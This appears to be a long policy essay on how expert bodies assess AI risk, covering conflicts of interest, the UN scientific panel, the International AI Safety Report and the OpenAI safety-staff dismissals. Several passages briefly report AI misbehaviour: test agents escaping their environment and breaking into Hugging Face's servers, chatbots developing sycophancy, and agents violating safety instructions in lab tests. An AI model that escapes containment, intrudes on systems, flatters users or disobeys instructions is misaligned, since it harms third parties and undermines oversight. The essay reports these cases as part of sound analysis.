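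A companion experiment examined how 764 municipal officials, most of them mayors, weigh evidence about programmes for young children. They were willing to give up lottery tickets worth about $36 on average to learn the result of a study, and about three quarters changed their beliefs when they saw it. But they paid too little attention to the size of a study. One study from Colombia had nearly 11 times as many participants as one from Jamaica, so by a standard statistical rule the officials should have given it nearly 11 times as much weight relative to their existing beliefs. They gave it only 1.8 times as much. An assessment weighs studies of different quality for its readers, and this result suggests that they need that help.

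Nearly all of Weiss's conditions for direct use were in place. The mayors had the authority to act, wanted more revenue and faced no strong opposition to a cheap letter, and an organisation they trusted brought them a clear answer. A government deciding whether to make AI companies retest their models would face higher costs and organised opponents. Even cheap changes may not be adopted. Stefano DellaVigna, Woojin Kim and Elizabeth Linos (2024) followed 73 trials in which American cities tested letters and other messages on their own residents, and found that the cities later adopted the tested version in only 27% of cases. Cities adopted the new version 67% of the time when they already sent a similar message, but only 12% of the time when they would have had to start sending one. The strength of the evidence had much less effect on adoption.

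The Brazilian experiment also does not separate the effect of findings from the effect of advice. The instructor showed an example letter and emphasised the features that had worked, which is close to telling a mayor what to do. Hjort and colleagues acknowledge that a recommendation without any evidence might have had the same effect.

### Acceptance rates of bodies that recommend

Bodies that make recommendations can count how many of them governments accept. Three that publish such records do so in quite different ways.

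| Body | Main audience | Measure of success | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government Accountability Office (GAO) | US federal agencies and Congress | Recommendations implemented within four years | Roughly 70% to 77% in recent years |
| National Transportation Safety Board | US regulators, manufacturers and transport operators | Recommendations that ended in acceptable action, with no time limit | More than 80% since 1967 |
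| Climate Change Committee | UK government and Parliament | Whether five-year limits on emissions match its advice | The first six limits all did |

These high rates show that governments do not routinely ignore expert bodies that tell them what to do, but the rates are not comparable with one another. The safety board, which investigates transport accidents, began calling for automatic train control after a collision in Connecticut in 1969. Congress required it on many lines in 2008, weeks after a crash near Los Angeles killed 25 people, and railways finished installing it in 2020. That recommendation would have counted as a failure on GAO's four-year measure. The Climate Change Committee's perfect record covers only targets. In 2024, the committee judged that Britain had credible plans for only about a third of the emission cuts needed to meet its 2030 target.

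An acceptance rate also does not measure influence, because a body may recommend what its audience is likely to accept. GAO shows agencies its drafts and publishes their comments, so its staff have a good idea beforehand which proposals agencies will resist. Suppose one body makes 100 cautious recommendations and agencies accept 80, of which they would have carried out 75 anyway. Another makes 100 bold ones and agencies accept 30, of which they would have carried out 10 anyway. The cautious body has the higher acceptance rate, but it changed five decisions while the bold one changed 20. Published records include the number of recommendations accepted, but nobody observes how many of those agencies would have carried out anyway. The same problem arises when a law follows an expert report, as California's AI law did in 2025, since legislators may already have wanted much of what the law contains.

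Legal duties to respond also raise the rates at which governments accept recommendations. The US transport secretary must reply to the National Transportation Safety Board within 90 days, and British ministers must give reasons if they set an emissions limit that differs from the Climate Change Committee's advice. A minister may find it easier to agree than to defend a refusal in public. Some of the apparent influence of recommendations may therefore come from the duty to answer them, and a government could also require replies to findings or policy options.

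### The missing comparison

None of this research isolates the effect of making recommendations. The case studies compare assessments that differ in many ways at once, and the Brazilian experiment compares a session with no session. GAO comes closer than most to a natural comparison, because its audits make recommendations and its technology assessments offer options. But an audit usually tells an agency how to fix its own programme, while a technology assessment informs Congress about a whole field, so a difference in their effects could come from the task rather than the recommendations.

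An experiment that randomly added a recommendation to the same findings would need to be very large. If about 42% of mayors adopt a policy after hearing the findings, and a recommendation would raise that share by five percentage points, researchers would need roughly 1,500 attending mayors in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At the attendance rate in Brazil, they would have to invite about 8,000 mayors, but the country has only 5,570 municipalities. An international panel advises fewer than 200 governments, so it could not detect an effect of that size by experimenting with its own reports.

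## Conflict-of-interest records and the question of capture

The more governments rely on an expert body, the more companies, donors and other governments stand to gain by influencing it. Refusing to make recommendations gives the body little protection, since a company may care as much about a finding that its product is dangerous as about a proposal to restrict it. Capture can come through money, appointments, staff or access to evidence. For each of these, the table lists what outsiders can learn from public records and what further evidence would show that it had distorted a panel's judgement.

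| Route | What a public record can reveal | What would count as proof |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Donors, amounts and conditions; members' grants, shares and patents | A finding that the authors softened after a donor complained |
| Appointments | Who nominated and chose the members, and who employs them | Messages showing that officials rejected qualified people for their likely conclusions |
| Staff | Who employs the drafters and who gives them orders | Changes that staff made on their employer's instructions, against the experts' wishes |
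| Access to evidence | Who produced each result and who was able to check it | Results that a supplier withheld and that would have altered a finding |

Critics rarely have evidence of the kind in the last column, so they often point to the conclusion instead: experts with industry ties reached a verdict that suits the industry. How much this proves depends on what an honest panel would have concluded. Suppose a reader starts with a suspicion s that a panel is captured. A captured panel would reach the convenient verdict with probability c, and an honest one with probability h. After seeing that verdict, the reader should put the probability of capture at:

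sc / (sc + (1 − s)h)

A critic might start with a 20% suspicion that a panel is captured and expect a captured panel to reach a particular verdict 95% of the time. If the panel then reaches that verdict, the suspicion should rise only to about 23% if an honest panel would reach it 80% of the time, but to about 70% if an honest panel would reach it 10% of the time. To infer capture from a verdict, a critic therefore needs an independent view of what the evidence supports, and few outsiders have one.

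### The Academies' committee on engineered crops

In May 2016, a 20-member committee of the US National Academies published a report on genetically engineered crops. The report stated that the committee "did not identify any conflicts of interest among its members". *Conflicts of interest among committee members* (Krimsky and Schwab, 2017) checked this by searching patents, journal disclosures, CVs and news articles for financial ties from 2012 onwards.

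Krimsky and Schwab found ten conflicts among six committee members. Five members had received research funding from companies with a stake in engineered crops, five had patents or patent applications in the field, and four had both. All of these interests favoured the technology. By their account, the six also supplied all of the committee's expertise in plant biotechnology, plant breeding and weed science, so they may have written whole chapters on those subjects. Under a 1997 law, the Academies may appoint a person with a relevant conflict only if they judge it unavoidable and disclose it promptly.

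The Academies replied that every member had complied with their policy, and that it was unfair to judge the committee by a definition its critics had chosen. The Academies asked about current interests and ignored shareholdings of $10,000 or less, whereas Krimsky and Schwab went back three years and set no minimum. But the minimum made no difference, because they had no access to members' investments and counted no shareholdings. The three-year period mattered for only one of the six, since the other five had patents or company funding while they served.

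The Academies have a better defence on the patents. Universities and research foundations owned most of the ones the study lists in detail, so an inventor would profit only through a share of any royalties, and the study did not establish that any inventor received any. The critics had a stake too, since Schwab worked for Food & Water Watch, which campaigns against engineered crops. That is a reason to check the study's evidence, and readers can do so easily because it cites a source for each conflict.

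None of this establishes that the committee's judgement was biased. It found no good evidence that engineered crops were riskier to eat than conventional ones, which suited the industry, but it also found no sign that genetic engineering had made American crop yields grow faster, which was unhelpful to the industry. Other scientific bodies had reached similar conclusions about food safety, so an honest committee would probably have done the same, and by the formula above the safety finding is weak evidence of capture. The non-disclosure was still a serious failure, because readers could not weigh the members' interests for themselves.

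The Academies had interests of their own. According to Krimsky and Schwab, Monsanto, DuPont and Dow had each given them up to $5 million, and a Monsanto representative sat on the board that helped oversee the study. The report listed the board's members but not the companies' gifts.

Donations from the Sackler family caused more embarrassment. In 2023, the *New York Times* reported that the Academies had accepted about $19 million from family members since 2000. Some of the donors belonged to the branch that owned Purdue Pharma, the maker of the opioid painkiller OxyContin. During the same period, the Academies advised the government on pain and opioids. In 2011, an Academies committee estimated that about 100 million American adults lived with chronic pain, a figure that critics later considered much too high. The Academies said that the gifts had never paid for advice on opioids. That addresses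 the suspicion that a donor bought a particular report, but not the worry that leaders will avoid offending donors who might give again. Proving influence would require evidence that the gifts affected a draft or the choice of committee members, which a list of donations cannot provide.

### Who gets to see a declaration

International bodies differ in how much they let the public see of their experts' declared interests. *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026) compares three of them. The European Medicines Agency, which evaluates drugs for the European Union, puts its experts' disclosure forms in a searchable database. The World Health Organization discloses members' interests ahead of meetings and reports. IPCC authors declare their interests in confidence, and a standing committee reviews the declarations.

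Anyone could use the medicines agency's database to repeat most of Krimsky and Schwab's work in an afternoon, whereas the IPCC's readers have to trust its confidential committee. The difference is partly justified, because a decision on a drug can be worth billions to one identifiable company, and a chapter on rainfall rarely is. Experts may also tell a confidential committee things they would not publish, and the IPCC depends on hundreds of volunteers who could refuse to serve. AI assessments are closer to the medicines agency's situation, because only a few companies build the most capable models and a finding about one model can affect its maker's sales.

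Publishing experts' interests does not by itself limit their influence. An expert can comply with a disclosure rule by declaring shares in a company and still draft the passage about its product. Tucker and colleagues therefore also want the UN's AI panel to have a standing conflict-of-interest committee and rules on when members must withdraw from a discussion.

### The UN panel's donors, members and staff

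Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund supported the panel's work with money or in kind, according to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026). The fund draws on the fortune of eBay's founder. Tucker and colleagues at Umeå University's AI Policy Lab reviewed the report in July 2026 and found no amounts, no conditions and no declarations of individual members' interests. They added that these omissions were not evidence of capture. The panel's founding resolution already requires members to disclose their interests, so publishing the declarations would take little extra work.

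Notes at the end of the critics' own article disclose that one of the critics, Virginia Dignum, served on the UN advisory body that proposed the panel, and that the website publishing the article has received money from the Omidyar Network. These disclosures don't settle whether either fact matters, which readers can decide for themselves.

The panel also has to write its own rules. Oweke explains in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that governments could not agree on detailed procedures, so they adopted a vague resolution that left the panel's co-chairs and vice-chairs to both set the rules and apply them. At the IPCC, a plenary of all member governments decides the conflict-of-interest policy. The UN panel's arrangement limits governments' influence, but it makes nobody outside the panel responsible for checking its leaders.

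By Oweke's count, four of the 40 members hold their main jobs at large American technology companies. They could influence the panel's text without a majority, because the members published their preliminary report as a "broad consensus", and a few determined people can get a sentence softened when a group seeks consensus. But much of the expertise on the most capable models is inside companies, so the panel would lose some of it by excluding them. Governments were also suspicious of each other's candidates. Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel* reports that Ukraine raised a possible conflict of interest over an expert whom Russia had nominated.

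The United States complained about "the nontransparent way" in which the UN chose the panel, according to the Inquirer. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), UNESCO and the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies had reviewed more than 2,600 candidates. These three UN bodies now help to run the panel's secretariat, so they helped choose the experts they serve. That overlap is common in international organisations, but it makes it more important to publish an account of how the final 40 were selected.

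The digital office's role is the most delicate because the office also works on AI policy for the UN. Oweke, who represented 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, says governments did not want to base the secretariat in that office and preferred to draw on a wider group of UN agencies. Yet according to the United Nations' *FAQ*, the head of the office coordinates the secretariat, with staff from ITU and UNESCO. The UN says the secretariat does not direct the scientific work and no UN office reviews or approves the findings.

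Three people from the United Nations University helped to edit and draft the report. As a safeguard, they answer to the panel on content and to the university only on administration. A published note describes this arrangement but does not mention the nine rapporteurs, who came from UN bodies such as UNESCO and the human rights office. Several of those bodies have their own AI programmes, and a rapporteur's summary of a discussion can affect what later drafts contain. Publishing the rapporteurs' instructions would be an easy way to show whom they answer to on content.

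McNeil (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN's Vision Entrenches It*, argues that the UN has a broader dependence on the dominant AI companies. The UN wants poorer countries to gain access to AI quickly, which may require computing power, models and training from those companies. Needing their help would give the UN a reason not to antagonise them. McNeil gives no example of a finding that changed for this reason, and the panel prominently reported that a few companies hold most of the power over AI. His argument is more about the UN's interests than the experts' conduct.

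### The British government's part in the AI Safety Report

The International AI Safety Report depends on the British government for much of its staff. Bengio and colleagues list 14 secretariat members. Nine work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, and five work at Mila, the Montreal research institute that Bengio founded. The British government also owns the report's copyright.

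The main safeguard is the writers' full discretion over the content. Bengio and colleagues add that the text does not necessarily represent the views of any supporting government, and that the writers decided which of the reviewers' comments to accept. These arrangements protect against an open order from a minister, but less well against the ordinary administrative influence a secretariat may have when it organises the review or summarises hundreds of comments for busy authors. The IPCC publishes reviewers' comments together with the authors' replies. A similar record for the AI report would let readers see whether the writers accepted the British institute's comments more often than those from, say, Brazil or Kenya.

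The institute that ran the assessment also has an interest in its subject, because it tests AI models and may gain staff and money if governments conclude that they need more independent testing. That conclusion could still be correct, just as doctors can be right that a country needs more hospitals. The institute's staff may also have been scrupulous, and somebody has to run an assessment by more than 100 experts.

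### Companies and philanthropies

People who worry about capture of AI assessments disagree about who is responsible, and some suspect the companies. Eighteen companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, reviewed a draft of the 2026 report. So did 30 organisations listed as civil society, one of which, NASSCOM, is the trade association of India's technology industry. Review gives companies a chance to correct errors, but also to press for milder wording. None of the report's writers lists any of the five companies named above as an affiliation, but a list of affiliations does not show shareholdings, consulting work or previous jobs.

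Others suspect philanthropies that focus on catastrophic risk. In 2023, *Politico* reported that Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work now called Coefficient Giving, had paid for fellows who worked on AI policy in Congress and federal agencies. Critics argued that this money drew officials' attention to speculative disasters and away from present harms. The same funder has supported the Centre for the Governance of AI and Epoch AI, which both employ writers of the 2026 report. Bengio is co-president of LawZero, a non-profit that develops AI intended to be safe and has received some of its funding from philanthropies concerned with catastrophic risk.

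Money from foundations and companies probably affects which questions researchers study more than the answers they give. A foundation that thinks AI could cause a catastrophe will hire people who already think so, and their work then makes up more of the literature that an assessment reviews. Nobody has to distort a result for this to happen. Company money can influence research just as indirectly. Oweke notes that industry funds much AI research and steers it towards commercial uses.

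The AI report's contributors include people who would be likely to object if either side dominated. Sayash Kapoor was one of the writers and Arvind Narayanan a senior adviser, and both are prominent sceptics of claims that AI will soon be catastrophic. Their presence is a better safeguard than a declaration of interests because they can challenge a one-sided passage before it appears, but outsiders cannot tell how often they did so or whether they succeeded. Most conflict-of-interest rules concentrate on companies, although a researcher whose salary depends on one foundation may find it as hard to disagree with that foundation as with an employer. A declaration that covered foundation grants as well as company money would at least treat both sources of influence alike.

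### Evidence that developers produce

An assessment panel whose members had no conflicts of interest would still depend on AI companies for much of its evidence. The companies hold the most capable models, the records of how people use them and the results of internal tests. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their own tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. The report's evidence that hackers use AI also comes partly from the companies' security analyses. Few outsiders could have produced either finding.

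Tucker and colleagues accuse the UN panel of inconsistency for warning that developers carry out many of the safety assessments of their own systems, then relying heavily on benchmark scores and forecasts from developers or groups close to them. The criticism is fair about labelling, because readers should know who produced each number, but it would be a much weaker reason for leaving the evidence out. The UN report describes the institutions that could provide independent assessments as "embryonic", so a panel that rejected company evidence would have little to say about the newest models.

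Company evidence can err in either direction. A developer that fears regulation may play down a danger, while one that wants to impress investors may exaggerate what its model can do. Selective release is harder to detect than a false statement. Suppose a developer runs 20 safety tests, the model fails five, and the developer publishes only the 15 passes. An assessor who cites every published result accurately will report a model with no known failures. The remedy is for developers to register their tests with an outside body beforehand, so that assessors can see how many results are missing.

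Legal duties have only partly solved the problem. European and Californian rules call for developers of the most advanced models to assess large-scale risks, but *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) says these rules largely leave the methods undefined. Two companies could therefore comply with the same rule and produce results that nobody can compare.

### The OpenAI dismissals

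Outside evaluators can check a company's evidence only if they have access to it, and they often rely on employees to help them. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped the test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI asked METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, to investigate independently, and METR published a detailed report in late August. About a month later, OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff: Tomek Korbak, who had been METR's technical contact; Mikita Balesni, who had also worked on the investigation; and Jasmine Wang, a programme manager.

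OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three safety researchers it fired "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, 2026). It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reports that OpenAI alleged a pattern of misconduct. The company did not give details or connect the dismissals with METR.

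In their open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni deny leaking information to the press and say they acted within the rules as they understood them. Korbak says OpenAI told him orally, not in writing, that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with people at other companies on commitments to keep AI models' reasoning open to monitoring. He says senior leaders knew of this work and that he removed sensitive details before sharing documents. Wang's case seems different. She says OpenAI's reason was her access to an executive's email, which the company had given her for recruiting and had failed to remove when she asked.

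The main disagreement is about whether the rules were clear. OpenAI says they were, whereas the letter describes an unprecedented investigation during which the company was still writing its policies. Dated copies of those policies would help settle this. OpenAI may have had good reason to act, since a company must protect security details and an employee can break a rule with good motives. But the public has only statements from the two sides, and neither side is neutral.

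The dismissals cannot have influenced METR's report, which was already out, but they could affect the next one. If employees believe they may be fired for speaking frankly with an evaluator, they will probably answer its questions and volunteer nothing else. The evaluator would then report accurately on incomplete information, and an international panel that cited the evaluator would repeat the omission without knowing it. Korbak and colleagues fear that OpenAI will use their dismissal to justify giving outside auditors less access. On 12 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had publicly promised independent evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's.

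## The two international AI assessments: texts, briefings and critics

Governments receive much of this incomplete evidence through two assessments that Yoshua Bengio leads. He chairs the International AI Safety Report and co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI with Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize.

### Who wrote the texts and who agreed with them

*International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) describes the first full edition as the work of 96 experts, who finished writing on 5 December 2024. Before its publication in January, OpenAI announced that a new model, o3, had far outscored earlier models on hard tests of programming and reasoning. Bengio added a signed note in which he asked readers to bear these results in mind and admitted that, until recently, he had thought one of them out of reach. By signing the note, he kept his own judgement separate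 from the text that the other experts had worked on.

The UN panel had much less time. The General Assembly appointed its 40 members in February 2026, and they wrote their preliminary report in about a month and a half, Ressa said at the launch briefing on 1 July. The United Nations has published a machine-generated transcript of the briefing. An IPCC assessment takes six or seven years, and Oweke points out that the long cycle allows extensive review.

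Ressa told reporters that the concern expressed in the report was "the minimum we all agree on", because the most contested claims had needed the most evidence and negotiation. This contradicts the panel's own disclaimer that "no member is expected to endorse every single point". She also overlooks that forty people negotiating towards the centre will drop disputed reassuring claims as well as disputed alarming ones, so the report is probably nearer the midpoint of their concern than the minimum.

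| | 2025 Safety Report | 2026 Safety Report | UN preliminary report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contributors | 96 experts | More than 100 experts, over 30 of them writers | 40 panel members |
| Subject | Risks of general-purpose AI, including bias, privacy and the environment | "Emerging risks" of the most capable general-purpose AI | Opportunities, risks and impacts, excluding military uses |
| Statement about disagreement | The experts "continue to disagree on several questions, minor and major" | The text may not represent the views of the chair or any contributor | A "broad consensus" of the members |

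Tucker and colleagues object that the UN panel smoothed over disagreements that its mandate required it to document. They are right about disagreements between members, because the text never identifies a minority view. The objection is less fair when applied to disagreements in the research, since the panel does report some of these. Its economic forecasts, for example, range from a productivity gain of under 1% in ten years to a scenario in which output rises tenfold and wages fall sharply. But a reader cannot tell how many members find either forecast credible.

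Britain anticipated this problem when the General Assembly appointed the panel. Its representative urged the panel's members to agree on how to manage differences of opinion and to publish their rules, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* (2026). Five months later, Tucker and colleagues were still asking what level of agreement counted as consensus. They also want the panel to grade its confidence in each finding. This modest reform would help officials more than a general assurance that most members agree with most of the text.

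### Does the evidence dilemma favour early action?

Both reports describe the evidence dilemma. In the 2026 Safety Report, Bengio and colleagues name a downside to acting early as well as a downside to waiting. The UN panel is less even-handed, because it warns that it may be too late to act by the time good evidence exists but names no particular harm from acting too soon.

A small model helps to show what the dilemma implies. Suppose that a danger is real with probability p and would cause a loss L if nobody acted. Protective measures cost K. Measures taken now would avert a share e of the loss, while measures taken later, after research has settled whether the danger is real, would avert a share w. Acting now costs K + p(1 − e)L on average. Waiting costs pK + p(1 − w)L, because the government then pays for the measures only if the danger is real. Acting now is cheaper when:

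pL(e − w) > (1 − p)K

If later measures would work at least as well as early ones, the left side is zero or negative and waiting is always cheaper. The table assumes a 20% chance of danger, a loss of 100 and measures that cost 5.

| Share of loss averted by acting now | Share averted by acting later | Average cost of acting now | Average cost of waiting | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20% | 13 | 17 | Act now |
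| 30% | 20% | 19 | 17 | Wait |
| 60% | 50% | 13 | 11 | Wait |
| 30% | 50% | 19 | 11 | Wait |

The dilemma therefore does not in itself favour early action. Whether to act early depends on how much good the measures would do and how much would be lost by waiting, and neither report estimates these quantities for any particular policy. It also depends on what the measures cost. At a cost of 1 instead of 5, acting now also becomes cheaper in the second and third rows. Some inexpensive measures, such as requiring companies to report serious incidents, also produce evidence, so a government can adopt them while postponing costlier decisions.

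The wording can still push readers in one direction. "Too late" is more vivid than "ineffective interventions", and an official who remembers only the UN version will probably feel pressure to act. At the briefing, the co-chairs were more balanced. Ressa said policy fails both when governments wait for evidence and when they act without it. Bengio, asked about jobs, said governments should take early signs of harm seriously without basing every decision on them.

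### A finding, a gap and a call for action

One of the UN panel's most prominent findings is that "there are no scientific guarantees that AI agents will not violate instructions". This is true, but the same is true of airline pilots, and the statement would hold whether agents disobeyed once in ten tasks or once in ten million. The panel adds that researchers have seen agents break instructions, including safety instructions in laboratory tests, which makes the warning more informative. An official deciding whether to let agents handle tax records would still want to know how often they break instructions.

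Bengio's standard of rigour may explain why scientists write findings in this form. In February 2026, he told a panel at the AI summit in New Delhi that scientists should claim only what they are "totally sure about", especially when policymakers will use it (transcript in Digital Watch, *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers Of*, 2026). Experts can be sure that a guarantee does not exist long before they can be sure of a probability. If they follow this rule, they will tend to report that proof is missing and leave out estimates that might be wrong, although by Jeffrey's argument, officials may need the estimates more.

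In its list of evidence gaps, the United Nations panel admits that research does not yet support a clear conclusion about how AI affects the labour market. The panel was less cautious earlier in the report, where it noted that employment had fallen by roughly 15%, in relative terms, among American workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI, while Danish data showed almost no effect. It called this contrast evidence that the same technology can have different results under different institutions. But the American figure covers only young workers, and the panel does not say that the Danish one does, so age could explain the difference just as well. Both numbers may be accurate, but the comparison encourages governments to reform their institutions on evidence that the panel later describes as inconclusive.

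The panel is also inconsistent about existing rules. It calls the current means of governing AI "insufficient", says that evidence of their effectiveness is thin, and ends a chapter by saying that most of the instruments needed already exist. All three could be true, for instance if good laws exist but nobody enforces them. The panel does not explain how they fit together, so a minister could quote the panel for or against new laws.

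Some of the panel's sentences go beyond findings. In a passage on AI and children, it writes, "Legal incentives are needed for companies to develop safer systems". The sentence names no actor, but only lawmakers can create legal incentives, so it is in effect a recommendation. The same passage argues against a complete ban on generative AI for minors, warning that it would block useful applications in education and health care. Elsewhere the panel calls a UN platform "one promising option" for continuing talks on AI, and writes that a fund proposed by the Secretary-General may help poorer countries.

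These may all be good ideas, but the panel offers them with little of the analysis that a recommendation needs, such as a discussion of costs, alternatives and likely objections. A body that denies making recommendations can avoid defending them, as it would have to if it made them openly.

The Safety Report also contains advice, though less explicitly. Alondra Nelson, a senior adviser to the report and a former White House science official, told the New Delhi panel that the report's sections end with "nods to policy". She praised it for not directing policy but also said that it was good at "steering" readers towards the implications. That is a fair description of policy-relevant assessment, which differs little from advice.

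### What the reports leave out

The second Safety Report, the 2026 edition, narrowed its scope to emerging risks and dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects. It also dropped the 2025 edition's separate sections on market concentration and on the gap between countries in AI research. It kept labour markets and human autonomy, and Nelson said that this wider view of risk was why she had stayed involved. In her view, harms that look manageable one at a time can damage democracy when they arrive together.

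The UN panel filled some of these gaps better than others. Its report covers market concentration and inequality between countries at length, and discusses privacy and bias. It gives environmental effects a single bullet point among its security findings and an entry in its list of evidence gaps, and mentions copyright only in passing. A government that read both 2026 reports would learn little about copyright, one of the most heavily litigated questions in AI. Complementary reports are sensible, but someone has to check that together they cover the subject.

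Tucker and colleagues think the UN panel also gives too much attention to the most advanced systems and to catastrophic risk, and too little to harms from AI that is already in wide use. They note that this emphasis matches the research interests of some of the panel's most prominent members, though they do not question those members' integrity. They object that the panel never explained how it ranked its topics, so readers cannot tell whether it judged frontier risks more important or simply has many members who study them.

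The report's contents partly address this. Of the eight chapters on what the evidence shows, only two are mainly about the abilities and control of advanced systems. The others cover market power, languages, inequality between countries, the conditions for useful adoption, disinformation and human rights. The break-in at Hugging Face, which became public soon after the report, also strengthened the case for studying AI agents. But even a good choice of topic needs an explanation, and the panel could publish a short account of how it chose with almost no effort.

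Tucker and colleagues also make a weaker criticism, that the panel may push governments towards reckless intervention by describing existing rules as inadequate for frontier models. Their example is an American order in June 2026 that forced Anthropic to disable two models for 18 days. The order came before the report, so it shows that governments can act abruptly without the panel's encouragement.

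### A definition without people

The panel's definition of AI provoked a separate dispute. *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* (Salvaggio, 2026) compares it with earlier definitions from the European Union and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, and finds that the people who build AI have gradually disappeared from the definitions.

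| Definition | Source of the system's objectives | Describes the system as designed? |
|---|---|---|
| OECD, 2019 | "Human-defined" | Yes |
| OECD, 2023 | "Explicit or implicit" | No |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | "Explicit or implicit" | Yes |
| UN panel, 2026 | Not mentioned | No |

The panel describes AI as machine systems that "perceive, learn and act". Salvaggio, a researcher in AI and the humanities at Cambridge, argues that such language makes AI look like a force of nature and hides the companies that decide how it behaves. His best example is the panel's statement that chatbots "have developed sycophancy", the habit of flattering users. Companies trained the chatbots on human ratings and then released them. Naming the companies would be just as accurate and would show legislators where to intervene.

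The best defence of the panel's definition is that it only has to tell readers which systems the report covers, just as a law can define "vehicle" without mentioning carmakers. The panel discusses responsibility elsewhere, writing that AI persuasion is "engineered, not inevitable" and that private firms make many of the decisions about training data, safeguards and release. It also has a reason to describe what systems do by themselves, because training can produce behaviour that no developer wanted. Salvaggio tends to treat such behaviour as engineered. A company can still be responsible for behaviour it did not intend, as a drug maker is for side effects, so the panel could report the behaviour and name the company.

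Salvaggio also attributes the definition partly to Bengio's concern with existential risk, the possibility that AI could destroy or permanently disempower humanity. His own comparison weakens this claim, since the OECD dropped "human-defined" in 2023, before the panel existed. He is more convincing when he cites the IPCC, which states plainly that human activity is warming the planet. The panel could write more about companies without recommending anything, because naming a cause is a finding.

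Other critics think neutrality itself is the mistake. The Manushya Foundation, a human rights group, calls the report "toothless" and wants the panel to make the ownership of AI its central finding. The panel's figures support part of this, since private firms produced 91% of notable AI models in 2025. But the foundation also wants the panel to say that harm will continue as long as the profit incentive remains. Evidence about ownership alone cannot establish that. The panel would have to compare for-profit developers with other kinds and then judge what society should give up to replace the for-profit ones.

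### The briefing of 1 July

Reporters at the launch kept asking what governments should do. One from Al Jazeera asked why the panel had not recommended an international body to examine models before release. The question was topical because the United States had lifted its order against Anthropic's models the night before. Bengio replied that making recommendations was not the panel's role. Ressa conceded that this might "sound like a cop-out".

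The co-chairs gave three reasons for refusing to make recommendations. Bengio said they would politicise the panel's work and damage its ability to present evidence. Ressa said restraint made the report usable in "Washington and Beijing and Manila". Both pointed out that the UN had created a separate Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where member states could discuss policy a few days later.

The Dialogue is the strongest of these reasons, because it gives policymaking to governments that can negotiate and answer for it. The claim about politicisation is harder to accept in full, since in experiments some recommendations have not measurably reduced trust in experts. Bengio cited the political wrangling over the IPCC's summaries in support, but the IPCC makes no recommendations either. Its summaries are political mainly because governments approve them line by line, a process the UN panel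 already avoids.

The refusal was also hard to sustain in conversation. Asked about urgency, Ressa listed independent testing, national safety institutes and incident reporting. She later gave advice on what to regulate, saying that better policy targets systems instead of individual outputs: "You regulate the persuasion and manipulation machinery itself." Bengio was more guarded, but when a Reuters reporter suggested that poorer countries would need some broader joint initiative, he answered, "I didn't say it, but yeah."

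None of this was improper, since Ressa was describing her panel's text, which does call for a shift from moderating content to changing how systems work. She also said she was speaking "not as a panel chair" when she remarked that journalists would have to take the issue to the public if governments failed to act. Still, a viewer would have had trouble telling her findings, options and opinions apart, and the headlines that followed were unlikely to separate them.

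UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged governments not to wait, then left the room out of respect for the panel's independence. But a press release that day (United Nations, 2026) includes his call on leaders to act "without delay" among quotations from the two co-chairs.

The UN's publicity again mixed findings with appeals in September, when the panel published a brief on the Hugging Face break-in. The United Nations' *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the press release for the brief, describes the panel's reports as "non-prescriptive" but quotes a member saying, "We need to adapt existing safeguards and develop new ones". It adds that the panel neither predicted a severe loss of control nor took the uncertainty about it as proof that AI will stay controllable. UN News, the organisation's own news service, was less careful and within a day presented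 the assessment as a demand, under the headline *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026), which the website Global Issues reprinted.

### Bengio as assessor and campaigner

Bengio does make recommendations outside his official roles. In 2023, he signed an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause training their most powerful systems for six months. He later supported a California AI safety bill that the governor vetoed, and in 2025 he signed a call to ban the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe. At the July briefing, he said that he and Ressa were active in policy debates.

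Bengio's defence is that the roles are separate, because the panel establishes facts and its members may then argue about values like anyone else. Appointing only experts who have never taken a position would exclude many of the people who know most about AI risk, and might favour people who hide their opinions over people who state them. Bengio's views are at least public, so critics can look for their influence in the text.

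The separation still depends on readers noticing which role Bengio is in, and he does not always make that easy. Speaking as co-chair in July, he said that no one knew whether AI would soon begin to improve itself rapidly, and that his role was "to raise a warning" that it could happen and that the world was not ready. Such a warning can be a legitimate part of an assessment, but coming from a well-known campaigner, it will sound to some listeners like part of the campaign. The panel could have a co-chair with no public position present the findings on which Bengio has campaigned, and would lose little by doing so.

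### A layer of policy options

At the New Delhi panel, Bengio suggested a way to make the reports more useful while keeping the ban on recommendations. He said that a step was missing between the scientific report and the political decision. Scientists, economists and other social scientists could set out "scientifically grounded policy options", including doing nothing, and describe the likely consequences of each. Politicians would then choose, since they have to weigh competing values and interests.

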